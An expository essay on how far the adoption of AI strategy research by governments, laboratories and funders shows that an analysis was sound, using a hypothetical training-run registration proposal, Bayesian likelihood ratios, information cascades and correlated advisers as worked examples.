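# Influence and Correctness in AI Strategy Research: What Adoption Shows About Whether an Analysis Was Sound

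## What influence and correctness mean in AI strategy research

AI strategy research is the study of what governments, AI laboratories, funders and others should do about advanced artificial intelligence, and in what order. Institutions sometimes act on its ideas long before anyone can tell whether the ideas were right. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper arguing that companies should register very large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) with a government office before starting them. Two years later, a government makes registration compulsory. How much can we learn about the quality of the paper from the fact that the law exists?

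People in the field often talk as if the adoption of an analysis showed a lot about whether it was sound. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI strategy careers*, a guide from 2022, lists a handful of successes in strategy research since 2015 and describes most of them by what other people came to believe. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide to the most abstract end of the field, offers a "track record of influence" as a reason to join. Yet the 2022 guide also quotes an expert who warns how hard it is to do strategy research that is "likely correct, convincing to others, and thorough enough to be action-guiding". An analysis can be convincing without being correct, so its adoption into law is at best evidence that it was convincing.

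### Who does the research and who acts on it

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) describes the field as a chain. Strategy researchers look for high-level goals. Tactics researchers look for plans that would reach them, policy developers turn the plans into precise requests, advocates take the requests to decision-makers, and civil servants or company staff carry them out. Lessons also travel back up the chain, since advocates learn what officials will accept. Clarke guessed that about 60 people then worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

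Some AI strategy researchers track the supply chain for AI chips or study how states governed nuclear weapons. Others forecast when AI will match human abilities or ask whether an agreement between rival companies would be legal under antitrust law.

Three kinds of institution adopt most of this research. Governments write laws and orders. Laboratories, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, set internal rules on testing and release. Funders, mostly philanthropic foundations, decide which work to pay for, and a forecast can directly change that decision. Clarke notes that if very powerful AI is close, slowly growing a large field of experts looks like a worse use of effort.

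### The parts of a strategy paper

A strategy paper contains several kinds of claim, and they can fail separately. Suppose the author of the registration paper makes these four:

- A fact: nine companies own enough computing hardware for a run of the size in question.
- A forecast: within three years, models trained at that scale will be able to help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack.
- A causal claim: if officials hear about a run before it starts, they will test the model in time, and companies will release fewer dangerous models.
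- A recommendation: compulsory registration above a stated amount of computation, an office with trained staff to follow up each entry, and a yearly review of the threshold.

The claims further down the list have weaker grounds. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that an intelligence estimate mixes indisputable facts with things that somebody knows but the analyst does not, and with things that nobody alive knows, often because they lie in the future or depend on decisions no one has made yet. The count of nine companies is probably something that somebody else knows, since each company knows its own stock of chips and outsiders estimate it. The forecast and the causal claim are guesses about things nobody knows.

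Readers easily confuse the forecast with the causal claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker told that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether a given action would change that probability. The imagined author could be right about cyberattacks and wrong that a register has any effect on them.

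In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) report that the computation used to train AI models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. They argue that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. They recommend that regulators use the amount of computation as a first filter, to trigger notification and closer testing, and generally not decide from that number alone which safeguards a developer must adopt. A legislature could easily adopt a computation threshold without this limit on its use.

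Some recommendations also rest on a value judgement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out several scenarios for AI development, rates the risk of catastrophe as unacceptable in all but one, and urges the US national security community to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. Two readers could agree on the size of the risk but disagree about whether it is acceptable. More generally, Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers differ in their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk, so a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may act differently.

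Adopters can also enact a recommendation without believing the forecast behind it, and this matters more for judging a paper by its adoption. The imagined government might enact the register because it is short of electricity and wants to know who is about to use a lot of it, without believing the forecast at all. A foundation might believe the forecast and pay for better cyber defences but ignore the register. Each adopter has endorsed only the part of the paper that suited its purpose.

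### Correct and sound

An analysis is *correct* if its facts, forecasts and causal claims are true and the action it recommends does what its author said it would do. It is *sound* if the evidence and reasoning available at the time supported it well, whether or not it later proves correct.

Kent's essay defends an estimate that he thought was sound but incorrect. On 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. On 14 October, aerial photographs showed the missile sites. Kent admitted that the agencies had been wrong, but argued that they had weighed the evidence fairly. Past Soviet caution pointed against such a risky move. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports from Cuba and found eight that might relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most two or three of these should have given analysts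 pause, and none had arrived before the estimate went out.

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, is an example of the opposite kind from the same episode. He felt that the missiles were coming and was correct, though on Kent's account the evidence then available did not support his view.

Kent had an interest in this argument because his own board produced the estimate. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, re-examined the defence in the CIA's own journal and called the judgment flawed. By then, everyone had known the outcome for 45 years. That had settled whether the estimate was correct, but its soundness was still open to dispute.

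The registration paper could also be sound but incorrect. It might extrapolate carefully from ten years of steady data, only for engineers to find a technique that gives small models the same dangerous abilities, so that officials end up watching the wrong runs. A careless rival paper might choose a threshold because it is a round number and still be correct, if that threshold happened to catch every dangerous model.

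People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 online participants. They all read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The patient, or in some versions his physician, chose to go ahead. Participants who were told that the operation had succeeded rated this decision higher than those who were told it had failed, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise. These were lay people judging one medical case, so applying the result to readers of policy analysis is an analogy, but it gives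 a reason to expect that a strategy paper will look better reasoned once things have gone well.

### Influence and the levels of adoption

*Influence* is the difference a piece of research makes to what others believe or do. Measuring it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the research, which nobody observes. *Adoption* is an institution acting on an idea, and outsiders can usually see it. It comes in levels:

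1. Officials read or cite the work. A briefing note lists the registration paper in a footnote. Reading alone barely counts as adoption, but little else happens without it.
2. Someone with standing endorses the idea. A minister praises registration in a speech.
3. Officials use it in a decision. The team drafting the bill takes its threshold from the paper.
4. The institution makes it binding. Parliament passes the law, with penalties.
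5. People keep it up in practice. Companies register, staff read the entries, and the next government leaves the law in place.

A regulation can be binding and still have little effect. Clarke warns that a subtle loophole can make one useless. If a law requires companies to register large training runs but lets them split one large run into two smaller ones, hardly anyone registers.

Scholars of research use have built similar scales. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked social scientists at Canadian universities what had become of their work over five years. Their ladder has six rungs, from passing results to practitioners up to seeing them applied, and none measures whether the research was correct. Of 1,229 respondents, 33 percent reported reaching the top rung and 29 percent did not reach the bottom one. The largest drop after the bottom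 rung came at citation, which 170 of the 800 respondents who reported that their work had been read and understood did not reach. The figures are generous because researchers reported on themselves and could pass a rung by answering "sometimes".

Adoption can also occur without influence. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of a 1979 article by the policy scholar Carol Weiss, decision-makers who have already taken a stand use research as ammunition, and agencies sometimes use it to deflect criticism. If the imagined ministry had drafted its register before the paper came out and cited the paper afterwards to look well advised, the paper would not have influenced the register.

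Research probably influences policy more often without formal adoption than with it. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* recounts Weiss's 1977 argument that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. An official who reads the registration paper may come to think that governments ought to know about large training runs, and may act on that view years later, on a different bill, without citing anyone.

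### Four combinations

Influence and soundness can therefore combine in four ways. In every cell of this table, the government has passed the same registration law.

| | Sound | Not sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Influential** | The author counted training runs from public records, tested the threshold on past models and stated the doubts. The drafting team worked from the paper and would not have written the law without it. | The author guessed the number of companies and assumed that registration prevents accidents. After a frightening incident a minister wanted a bill within weeks, and the drafters copied the paper's threshold. |
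| **Not influential** | The author did the same careful work, but officials had settled the bill a year earlier for reasons of their own. Nobody in the ministry opened the paper. | The author did the same guesswork. The ministry added a citation to a finished bill because the paper agreed with it. |

The law is compatible with all four cells, so it cannot show which one the paper belongs in. It can still raise the odds that the paper is sound, if governments enact ideas from sound papers more often than ideas from unsound ones. The size of that increase depends on how much adoption is due to things like timing, politics or a trusted advocate.

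### Why outcomes seldom settle the matter

Waiting to see whether the policy works is a reasonable way to judge some parts of a strategy paper, since anyone can soon check a count of companies or a forecast about next year's models. The parts that matter most to an adopter are harder to check this way.

Many of the outcomes that would test a strategic analysis come late. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can score forecasters on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), because it is a one-time event that had not happened when they wrote. Forecasters who score well on short, well-defined questions may not do as well on long, vague ones. In the meantime, errors can persist. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda contrasts strategy with laboratory work on AI models,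 where researchers keep getting corrective evidence from experiments. Someone with a bad view of the strategic picture may never see enough evidence to give it up.

People act on analyses before they know whether they are correct. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which warned of imminent global famine. Many Indian states later made sterilisation a condition of water, electricity and ration cards, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours now calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. The sequence of events does not show how much of this the book caused. If 80,000 Hours is right about the fears, Ehrlich was wrong, but whether his argument was sound depends on the evidence available in 1968.

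Policies also lack a comparison case, since nobody can observe how a country with the register would have fared without it. Suppose serious incidents with large models had averaged two a year, and only one occurs in the first year under the law. Even if the law had no effect and incidents continued at random at the old rate, about 41 percent of years would have one or none. A bad year would be just as hard to interpret, since the cause might be a loophole or an understaffed office rather than the paper's reasoning.

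The hardest case to judge is a warning that people heed. Suppose the imagined author predicts a disaster unless companies register, the government sets up a register, and no disaster comes. The register may have prevented it, or the danger may never have existed, and the record looks the same either way. Other forecasts can help make themselves true. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the progress they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became a target that chip companies planned around, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

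## How much adoption should raise confidence: the calculation

Because outcomes seldom settle whether a strategy paper was sound, a reader may have little to go on except the paper itself and the news that someone has adopted it. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability after learning something new, gives a way to work out how much that news is worth. It is easiest to use with odds. A reader who thinks a paper has a 40 percent chance of being sound gives it odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. On learning that an institution has adopted the paper's recommendation, the reader should revise the odds like this:

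posterior odds = prior odds × P(adopted | sound) / P(adopted | unsound)

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(adopted | sound) is the probability that the institution adopts the recommendation if the paper is sound, and P(adopted | unsound) is the probability if it is not. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, and it measures how much more probable adoption is if the paper is sound than if it is not.

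The strength of adoption as evidence depends only on the ratio of the adoption rate for sound proposals to the rate for unsound ones. If a ministry enacts 90 percent of both, the ratio is 1 and its decision should not change the reader's confidence. If it enacts 3 percent of sound proposals and half a percent of unsound ones, the ratio is 6, and enactment should raise the reader's confidence from 40 percent to 80 percent. People often ignore how frequently bad ideas are adopted when they reason that good ideas tend to be adopted, that this idea was adopted, and that it is therefore probably good.

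The result depends on the reader's prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply. A sceptic who starts at 10 percent and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 6 ends at 40 percent, so two readers can agree on how strongly a law supports a paper and still disagree about whether the paper is sound.

### How many adopters check the analysis

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI strategy papers, so the rates in the examples about papers and adopters below are invented, with values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

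Suppose that some institutions check an analysis before acting on it. They adopt 60 percent of sound papers and 10 percent of unsound ones. The rest do not check, and they adopt 30 percent of papers of either kind. If the share that checks is w, then

P(adopted | sound) = 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w)

P(adopted | unsound) = 0.1w + 0.3(1 − w)

A reader who does not know which type of institution adopted the paper, and who starts at 40 percent, should end up as follows.

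| Share of institutions that check (w) | Sound papers adopted | Unsound papers adopted | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 26% | 1.38 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 20% | 2.25 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 14% | 3.86 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 80% |

If 40 percent of all papers are sound, institutions adopt 30 percent of papers in every row, so counting adoptions cannot show which row describes the world. It would help more to know whether anyone on the institution's staff could have tested the forecast, and whether the institution has ever examined a convenient proposal and turned it down.

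The ratio also differs between claims in the same paper. The ministry that enacts a register of training runs because it is short of electricity may have counted the companies carefully, since it needs to know who will use the power. The ratio could therefore be high for the paper's count of companies, but it is 1 for the forecast about cyberattacks, which the ministry never considered.

Adoption is even weaker evidence that the paper is correct. Suppose that 60 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones turn out to be correct, and that adopters know nothing about the future beyond what makes a paper sound. A paper with a 40 percent chance of being sound then has a 42 percent chance of being correct. Adoption raises that to 44 percent if its likelihood ratio is 1.38, and to 52 percent if the ratio is 3.86.

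### What non-adoption is worth

The same rule applies when an institution considers a paper and turns it down. If 80 percent of institutions check, institutions overall reject 46 percent of sound papers and 86 percent of unsound ones. The ratio for a rejection is then 0.53, and the reader's confidence that the paper is sound falls from 40 percent to 26 percent. If only 20 percent check, the ratio is 0.86 and confidence falls to 37 percent.

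Most papers probably never reach anyone with the power to adopt them. Suppose that one paper in twenty does, whether it is sound or not, and that 80 percent of institutions check. The ratio for adoption is still 3.86, because the one-in-twenty chance appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The ratio for non-adoption is now 0.98, which lowers the reader's confidence only from 40 percent to 39.5 percent. When few papers reach anyone who could adopt them, non-adoption is almost no evidence against a paper, even though adoption may be decent evidence for one.

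### Political fit and explaining away

Adopters also prefer some ideas to others before reading the analysis. Suppose that when an idea suits an adopter politically, the adopter takes it up with probability 0.6 if the paper is sound and 0.5 if it is not, a ratio of 1.2. When the idea does not suit the adopter, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05, a ratio of 6. Suppose also that 400 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that half of the sound papers and half of the unsound ones suit the adopter.

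| | Idea suits the adopter | Idea does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 200, of which 120 adopted | 200, of which 60 adopted |
| Unsound papers | 300, of which 150 adopted | 300, of which 15 adopted |
| Share of the adopted papers that are sound | 44% | 80% |

A reader who knows only that a paper is among the 345 adopted should put its chance of being sound at 52 percent. If the reader then learns that the idea was just what the government wanted, the chance drops to 44 percent. If the reader instead learns that the government disliked the idea and adopted it anyway, the chance rises to 80 percent.

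Statisticians call the drop *explaining away*. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an invented fever carried by three kinds of mosquito. A positive test for the fever makes a bite from each kind more probable. If a further test shows a bite from the first kind, that bite explains the fever, and the probability of a bite from either of the others falls again. Adoption is like the fever, and soundness and political fit are two of its possible causes.

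Across all 1,000 papers, fit and soundness are unrelated, with 40 percent of ideas sound whether or not they suit the adopter. Among the adopted papers there is a strong negative relation, which the adopter's choices created because convenient ideas need less help from good reasoning to be adopted. A historian who studied only adopted ideas might conclude that politically convenient analysis tends to be worse reasoned, which is false in this example. Among the 655 papers that were not adopted, the relation almost vanishes (35 percent of the ideas that suit the adopter are sound, against 33 percent of those that do not).

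Confirming one cause sometimes raises belief in another instead of lowering it, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. This could happen with policy ideas in two ways.

A paper's fit with what officials already want may be correlated with its soundness, because the officials may have seen the same evidence as the researcher. If 80 percent of sound papers suit the adopter but only 20 percent of unsound ones do, and the adoption rates stay the same, then 76 percent of the adopted papers that suit the adopter are sound, compared with 50 percent of the adopted papers that do not.

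An adopter may instead require a paper to be both welcome and sound. Suppose a regulator rejects almost everything that clashes with government policy and examines the rest carefully, so that it adopts 60 percent of papers that are both welcome and sound and 5 percent of all others. Among welcome papers, sound ones are 12 times as likely to be adopted as unsound ones. Among unwelcome papers that ratio is 1, because the few that are adopted get in by accidents unrelated to their quality.

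How much to discount the adoption of a convenient idea therefore depends on whether adopters accepted it because it was convenient or went on to check it. A minister who needs a bill within weeks of an incident is likely to adopt a convenient idea without checking it. A standing regulator with technical staff is more likely to check it first.

Readers who need to discount will probably discount too little. Cruz and colleagues report that in several earlier experiments people explained away less than the probabilities required. In their own study, fifty online participants estimated the chances of mosquito bites, so the result applies to readers of policy papers only by analogy.

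### What adoption adds for someone who has checked the paper

The calculations so far are for a reader who has not examined the analysis. Suppose that a reader spends a week on the registration paper, recounts the companies, reruns the forecast and finds no mistake. The reader then hears that a ministry adopted the paper after its own analysts had done the same work on the same data. The ministry's decision was evidence about the quality of the paper's reasoning, but this reader has already seen the reasoning. The reader's check *screens off* the adoption, which means that once the reader has the first piece of information, the second leaves the probability where it was:

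P(sound | reader's check, adopted) = P(sound | reader's check)

This holds only to the extent that the reader knows everything the adopter knew. A ministry may be able to demand chip purchase records that no outsider can see, in which case its decision supports the count of nine companies in a way the reader's recount could not. Officials who have run other registers know something about how companies fill in forms, so their willingness to run this one is some evidence for the paper's causal claim, which the reader had no good way to test.

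Readers also make mistakes, so a second competent check is useful even if it uses the same data. Suppose the reader's check passes 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones. A pass raises the reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 40 percent to 64 percent. If the ministry is 3.86 times as likely to adopt a sound paper as an unsound one, and its staff make different mistakes from the reader, adoption raises that confidence to 87 percent. If its staff use the same method and would miss the same flaws, confidence stays close to 64 percent.

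The reverse does not hold, so someone who knows the ministry's verdict can still learn from the paper. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that many views in current epistemology rely on the principle that a rational judgement makes the evidence behind it redundant, and that this principle is false. A yes-or-no verdict on a strategy paper leaves out most of what the analysts found, including how close the decision was and which of the four claims they believed.

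### Two adopters

When a second institution adopts the same idea, the rule is the same, but the probabilities for the second institution have to take account of the first:

ratio for A and B together = P(A adopts | sound) / P(A adopts | unsound) × P(B adopts | A adopted, sound) / P(B adopts | A adopted, unsound)

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this expression to ask when the number of experts on one side of a dispute should impress a layperson. The extreme case in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, true or false. Both probabilities in the second fraction are then 1, so the fraction is 1 and a follower's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

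B's agreement with A adds evidence only if B is more likely to agree when A is right than when A is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. B may reach the view without A, for example by running a separate experiment. Or B may start from A's reasons, think of objections that A never considered, and find that they fail. So a government that copies a neighbour's register can still add evidence if its officials looked for loopholes first.

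Goldman's principle is that opinions that are not independent should not count more than once. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to need care in at least one respect, because the choice of whom to copy can carry information. A small country may have no staff who can assess a training-run register but a good sense of which foreign agencies do careful work. If it copies only those agencies, its decision is evidence about the agency it copies and, indirectly, about the paper. The decision adds no evidence for a reader who already knows how good the agency is.

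### Many adopters: information cascades

Strategy ideas often spread through a sequence of institutions, each of which can see what the earlier ones did. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each of 100 people also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels their own tip for B, so they go to A because of the 51 percent chance. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have gone to A with either tip, and goes to A for the same reason. All 100 end up in A, although their combined tips are almost conclusive evidence that B is better.

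Economists call this an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which each person copies earlier ones and sets aside private evidence. Each person in the queue makes the best use of what they can see, but as a result no one else learns what that person's own tips were.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculate how often such a run settles on the wrong choice. Their model fits governments deciding in turn whether to adopt a register. Suppose the case for the register is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each government makes a private inquiry that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each government sees what earlier governments decided but not what their inquiries found, and it tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

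1. The first government follows its own inquiry.
2. The second government can tell from this what the first inquiry found. If its own inquiry agrees, it does the same. If not, the two findings cancel and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose that both adopted. If the case is sound, this happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595. If it is unsound, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. The likelihood ratio is 3.05. An unfavourable inquiry by the third government has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying the two gives 1.31, which is still above 1, so the third government adopts even if its own inquiry told against the register.
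4. The fourth government knows that the third would have adopted in any case. It has learned nothing new, so it is in the same position and also adopts, as does every government after it.

Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If one of the first two governments adopts and the other rejects, their findings cancel and the third decides as if it were the first. Each successive pair has a 21 percent chance of splitting this way, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten governments is about 0.04 percent.

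Since a split only restarts the process, the probability that the cascade ends up on the right side is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 percent. An observer should apply the same ratio, 0.595/0.195 or about 3.05, whether ten governments adopt the register or a hundred do. If ten governments had each relied only on their own inquiry, ten adoptions would have a ratio of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, which would raise even odds to a probability of 99.98 percent.

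One rejection can also make others more likely. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch imagine their own paper going to a second journal, where the referee has heard that the first journal rejected it. That referee leans towards rejection, and a third referee who knows about both rejections leans further. An idea that several funders have declined may therefore have been seriously evaluated only once.

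Adoption is even weaker evidence when the first mover has a good reputation. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of theory, shows that if the first decider's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second decider copies at once. The whole sequence then contains one inquiry's worth of information, and the ratio is about 2.3 instead of 3.05. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from simply following the seniors. In AI policy the order tends to be the opposite, since governments with large technical agencies can move first.

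Real people do copy earlier choices, even when the stakes are high. The review cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In an experiment with separate online music markets, where people could see what others had downloaded, the popularity rankings of the same songs had little in common from one market to the next. Both studies are of individuals making personal choices, whereas a government has lawyers, lobbyists and a parliament to satisfy.

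The model also depends on the choice being coarse, such as yes or no, so that a government with slight doubts acts exactly like one with none. According to the review, cascades do not form when actions can vary finely with each decider's evidence, because later deciders can keep learning from those actions. A government that sets its own registration threshold, higher or lower than its neighbour's, therefore reveals more about its own evidence than one that copies the figure exactly.

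Adding one or two options is not enough and can make things worse. Suppose a decider's loss grows as the square of the distance from the right answer. If the only options are full adoption and rejection, a first decider whose evidence is 70 percent reliable follows that evidence. If there is also a halfway option, the first decider takes it whatever the evidence says, because it limits the damage from being wrong. Everyone after that takes it too. If several countries adopt voluntary registers, the reason may be only that each found the middle course safe.

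### Advisers, funders and papers in common

Adopters' decisions can be correlated even if no adopter looks at another's. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list the usual reasons experts agree: they have similar training, see the same data, and use similar methods. Institutions that adopt AI strategy research may also hire the same advisers, take money or staff from the same foundation, or rely on the same paper, and policy documents tend to cite a small number of authors.

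Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how quickly this eats up the value of numbers. In their model, several experts estimate the same quantity, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Then J experts are worth only

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7, and no number of experts, however large, is worth more than 3.3. The formula is for numerical estimates, so applying it to yes-or-no adoptions is a rough borrowing, but it would shrink the ratio for ten adopters from about 4,800 to about 10.

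Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. The formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, so these figures cannot be entered directly, because judgements also correlate when they are accurate. They do suggest that independence is a poor default assumption.

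Even a small chance that adopters relied on a common source greatly weakens the evidence from adoption. Take ten governments again, each with an inquiry that is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they all followed one adviser, who is also right 70 percent of the time. If the case for the register is unsound, ten independent inquiries would all favour it only about 6 times in a million, but a single adviser would wrongly favour it 30 percent of the time, producing ten adoptions. Nearly all the probability of ten governments being wrong together therefore comes from the shared adviser, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4,800 to 3.2. Even with a 1 percent chance of a common adviser, it is only 12. Anyone counting adopters as independent evidence has to rule out a shared source almost completely, which is hard in small policy communities.

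Shared funding has a similar effect if it biases conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical company sponsors. Some of that gap may come from companies testing only their more promising drugs. Still, if one foundation pays the researcher who wrote the paper, the group that lobbied for its proposal and the fellow who drafted the law, the three apparent endorsements may reflect only one judgement.

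A widely read paper can have the same effect as an adviser. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their review that if a public report comes out before anyone has decided, and it is slightly more reliable than each decider's own evidence, everyone follows the report from the start. On average they do worse than they would have without it, because nobody's private evidence enters the record. So several adoptions that all cite the registration paper may provide no more evidence than the paper itself.

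People who forecast AI have noticed this problem in their own discussions. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the suspicion that everyone is updating on everyone else's dates for advanced AI as if they were independent, when the knowledge all comes from the same ten or so people. The remedy in its title is for people to make clear whose views they are relying on. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, another forum post on timelines, usually states probabilities close to a view formed without deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades".

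The cascade model shows why that habit is useful. If the second government always follows its own inquiry instead of sometimes tossing a coin, and the third knows this, two adoptions give the third stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.49/0.09, or 5.4, instead of 3.05.

Agreement among experts also does not seem to be much of a guide to their accuracy in practice. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed panels of experts who had estimated quantities whose true values later became known, and found that the experts' level of agreement did not predict the panel's performance.

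### When a cascade breaks

The main reply to this argument is that cascades are weak, so an idea that has stayed in force for a long time has probably survived some tests. A cascade rests on only a couple of inquiries, however many governments have joined, and every government in it can work this out. Suppose that after fifty adoptions an unfavourable public report on the register appears, as reliable as a single government's inquiry. The ratio falls from 3.05 to 1.31. If the next government's own inquiry is also unfavourable, its ratio is 0.56 and it rejects the register, so private evidence affects decisions again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that a report slightly weaker than a single inquiry can have the same effect.

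Public reports can correct most of these mistakes over time. When private evidence is 75 percent reliable and there are no public reports, the model ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. With an average of one public report per thousand deciders, the figure after a thousand decisions is 86 percent, and with an average of ten it is 98 percent.

A New Mexico village of 84 maize growers may be a real example. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from none in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. Anyone who judged the seed by its adoption rate would have been badly misled in 1947 but not in 1949.

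How much this should reassure us about AI strategy depends on whether the corrective evidence arrives. A grower finds out what the maize tastes like at the first meal, but good public evidence about a forecast of what models will be able to do in three years, or a claim that registration prevents accidents, may take years to appear or never appear. In some fields, though, evaluators measure whether an idea works before anyone decides on it, as a number of US city governments have done with their own programmes.

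The model also assumes that every decider can choose freely, but governments that have already passed a law must find parliamentary time to repeal it, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep a rule that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch distinguish cascades from conformity that rests on penalties or on the advantage of doing what others do. Such conformity grows more robust as more people join. If governments keep the register because trading partners expect it, its survival after an unfavourable report is no evidence that the report was wrong.

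## Why governments, laboratories and funders take up ideas

The likelihood ratio for an adoption depends on what led the adopter to act. Political scientists have studied why institutions take up ideas for about half a century, and their explanations include timing, political fit, the credibility of the messenger, simplicity and usefulness to a coalition. Nearly all of their evidence comes from governments. The same explanations plausibly apply to laboratories and funders, which do not hold elections but do have boards, budget cycles, trusted advisers and allies they want to keep.

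### Using research to decide, to think or to justify

To understand why an institution took up an idea, it helps to know first how it used the research. The policy scholar Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, which later scholars often reduce to three. Officials may use a study to make a decision, in which case different findings would have led to a different decision. They may take from it a way of seeing the problem. Or they may use it to justify a decision they have already made.

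Adoption tests research only when officials use it to decide. Suppose a ministry asks its staff whether the threshold in the registration paper would have caught the dangerous models of the past five years, and is ready to drop the paper if the answer is no. An unsound paper is then less likely to be adopted. A ministry that has already picked a threshold and wants a paper with the same number will cite that paper however bad its reasoning, so the citation is no evidence of whether the paper is sound (the likelihood ratio is 1). When research changes how officials think, it has at least persuaded them, but nobody can tell which later decisions to credit to it.

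### Timing

The best-known account of timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* studied the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain, Kingdon rejected the idea that governments find a problem, ask for options and pick the best one. He thought that attention to problems, work on solutions and political motives run in separate "streams" that only occasionally meet. The process goes roughly like this:

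1. Specialists in universities, agencies and pressure groups work up proposals, often for some other problem or for reasons of their own. In one of the extracts from Kingdon's book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he mentions keeping a job or expanding a unit.
2. The specialists circulate and amend their proposals, sometimes for years. Proposals tend to survive if they are technically feasible, affordable, acceptable to other specialists and to the public, and likely to interest elected politicians.
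3. An accident, a statistic or a failing programme draws attention to a problem. The attention seldom lasts unless people were already worried.
4. A change of government or of public mood makes politicians willing to act.
5. A "policy entrepreneur", someone who has invested heavily in a favourite solution, attaches it to the problem while attention lasts.

This short period is called the *policy window*, and most windows close before anyone uses them. According to *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017), it is too late to devise a new solution once an issue has attention. Governments therefore take one that already exists.

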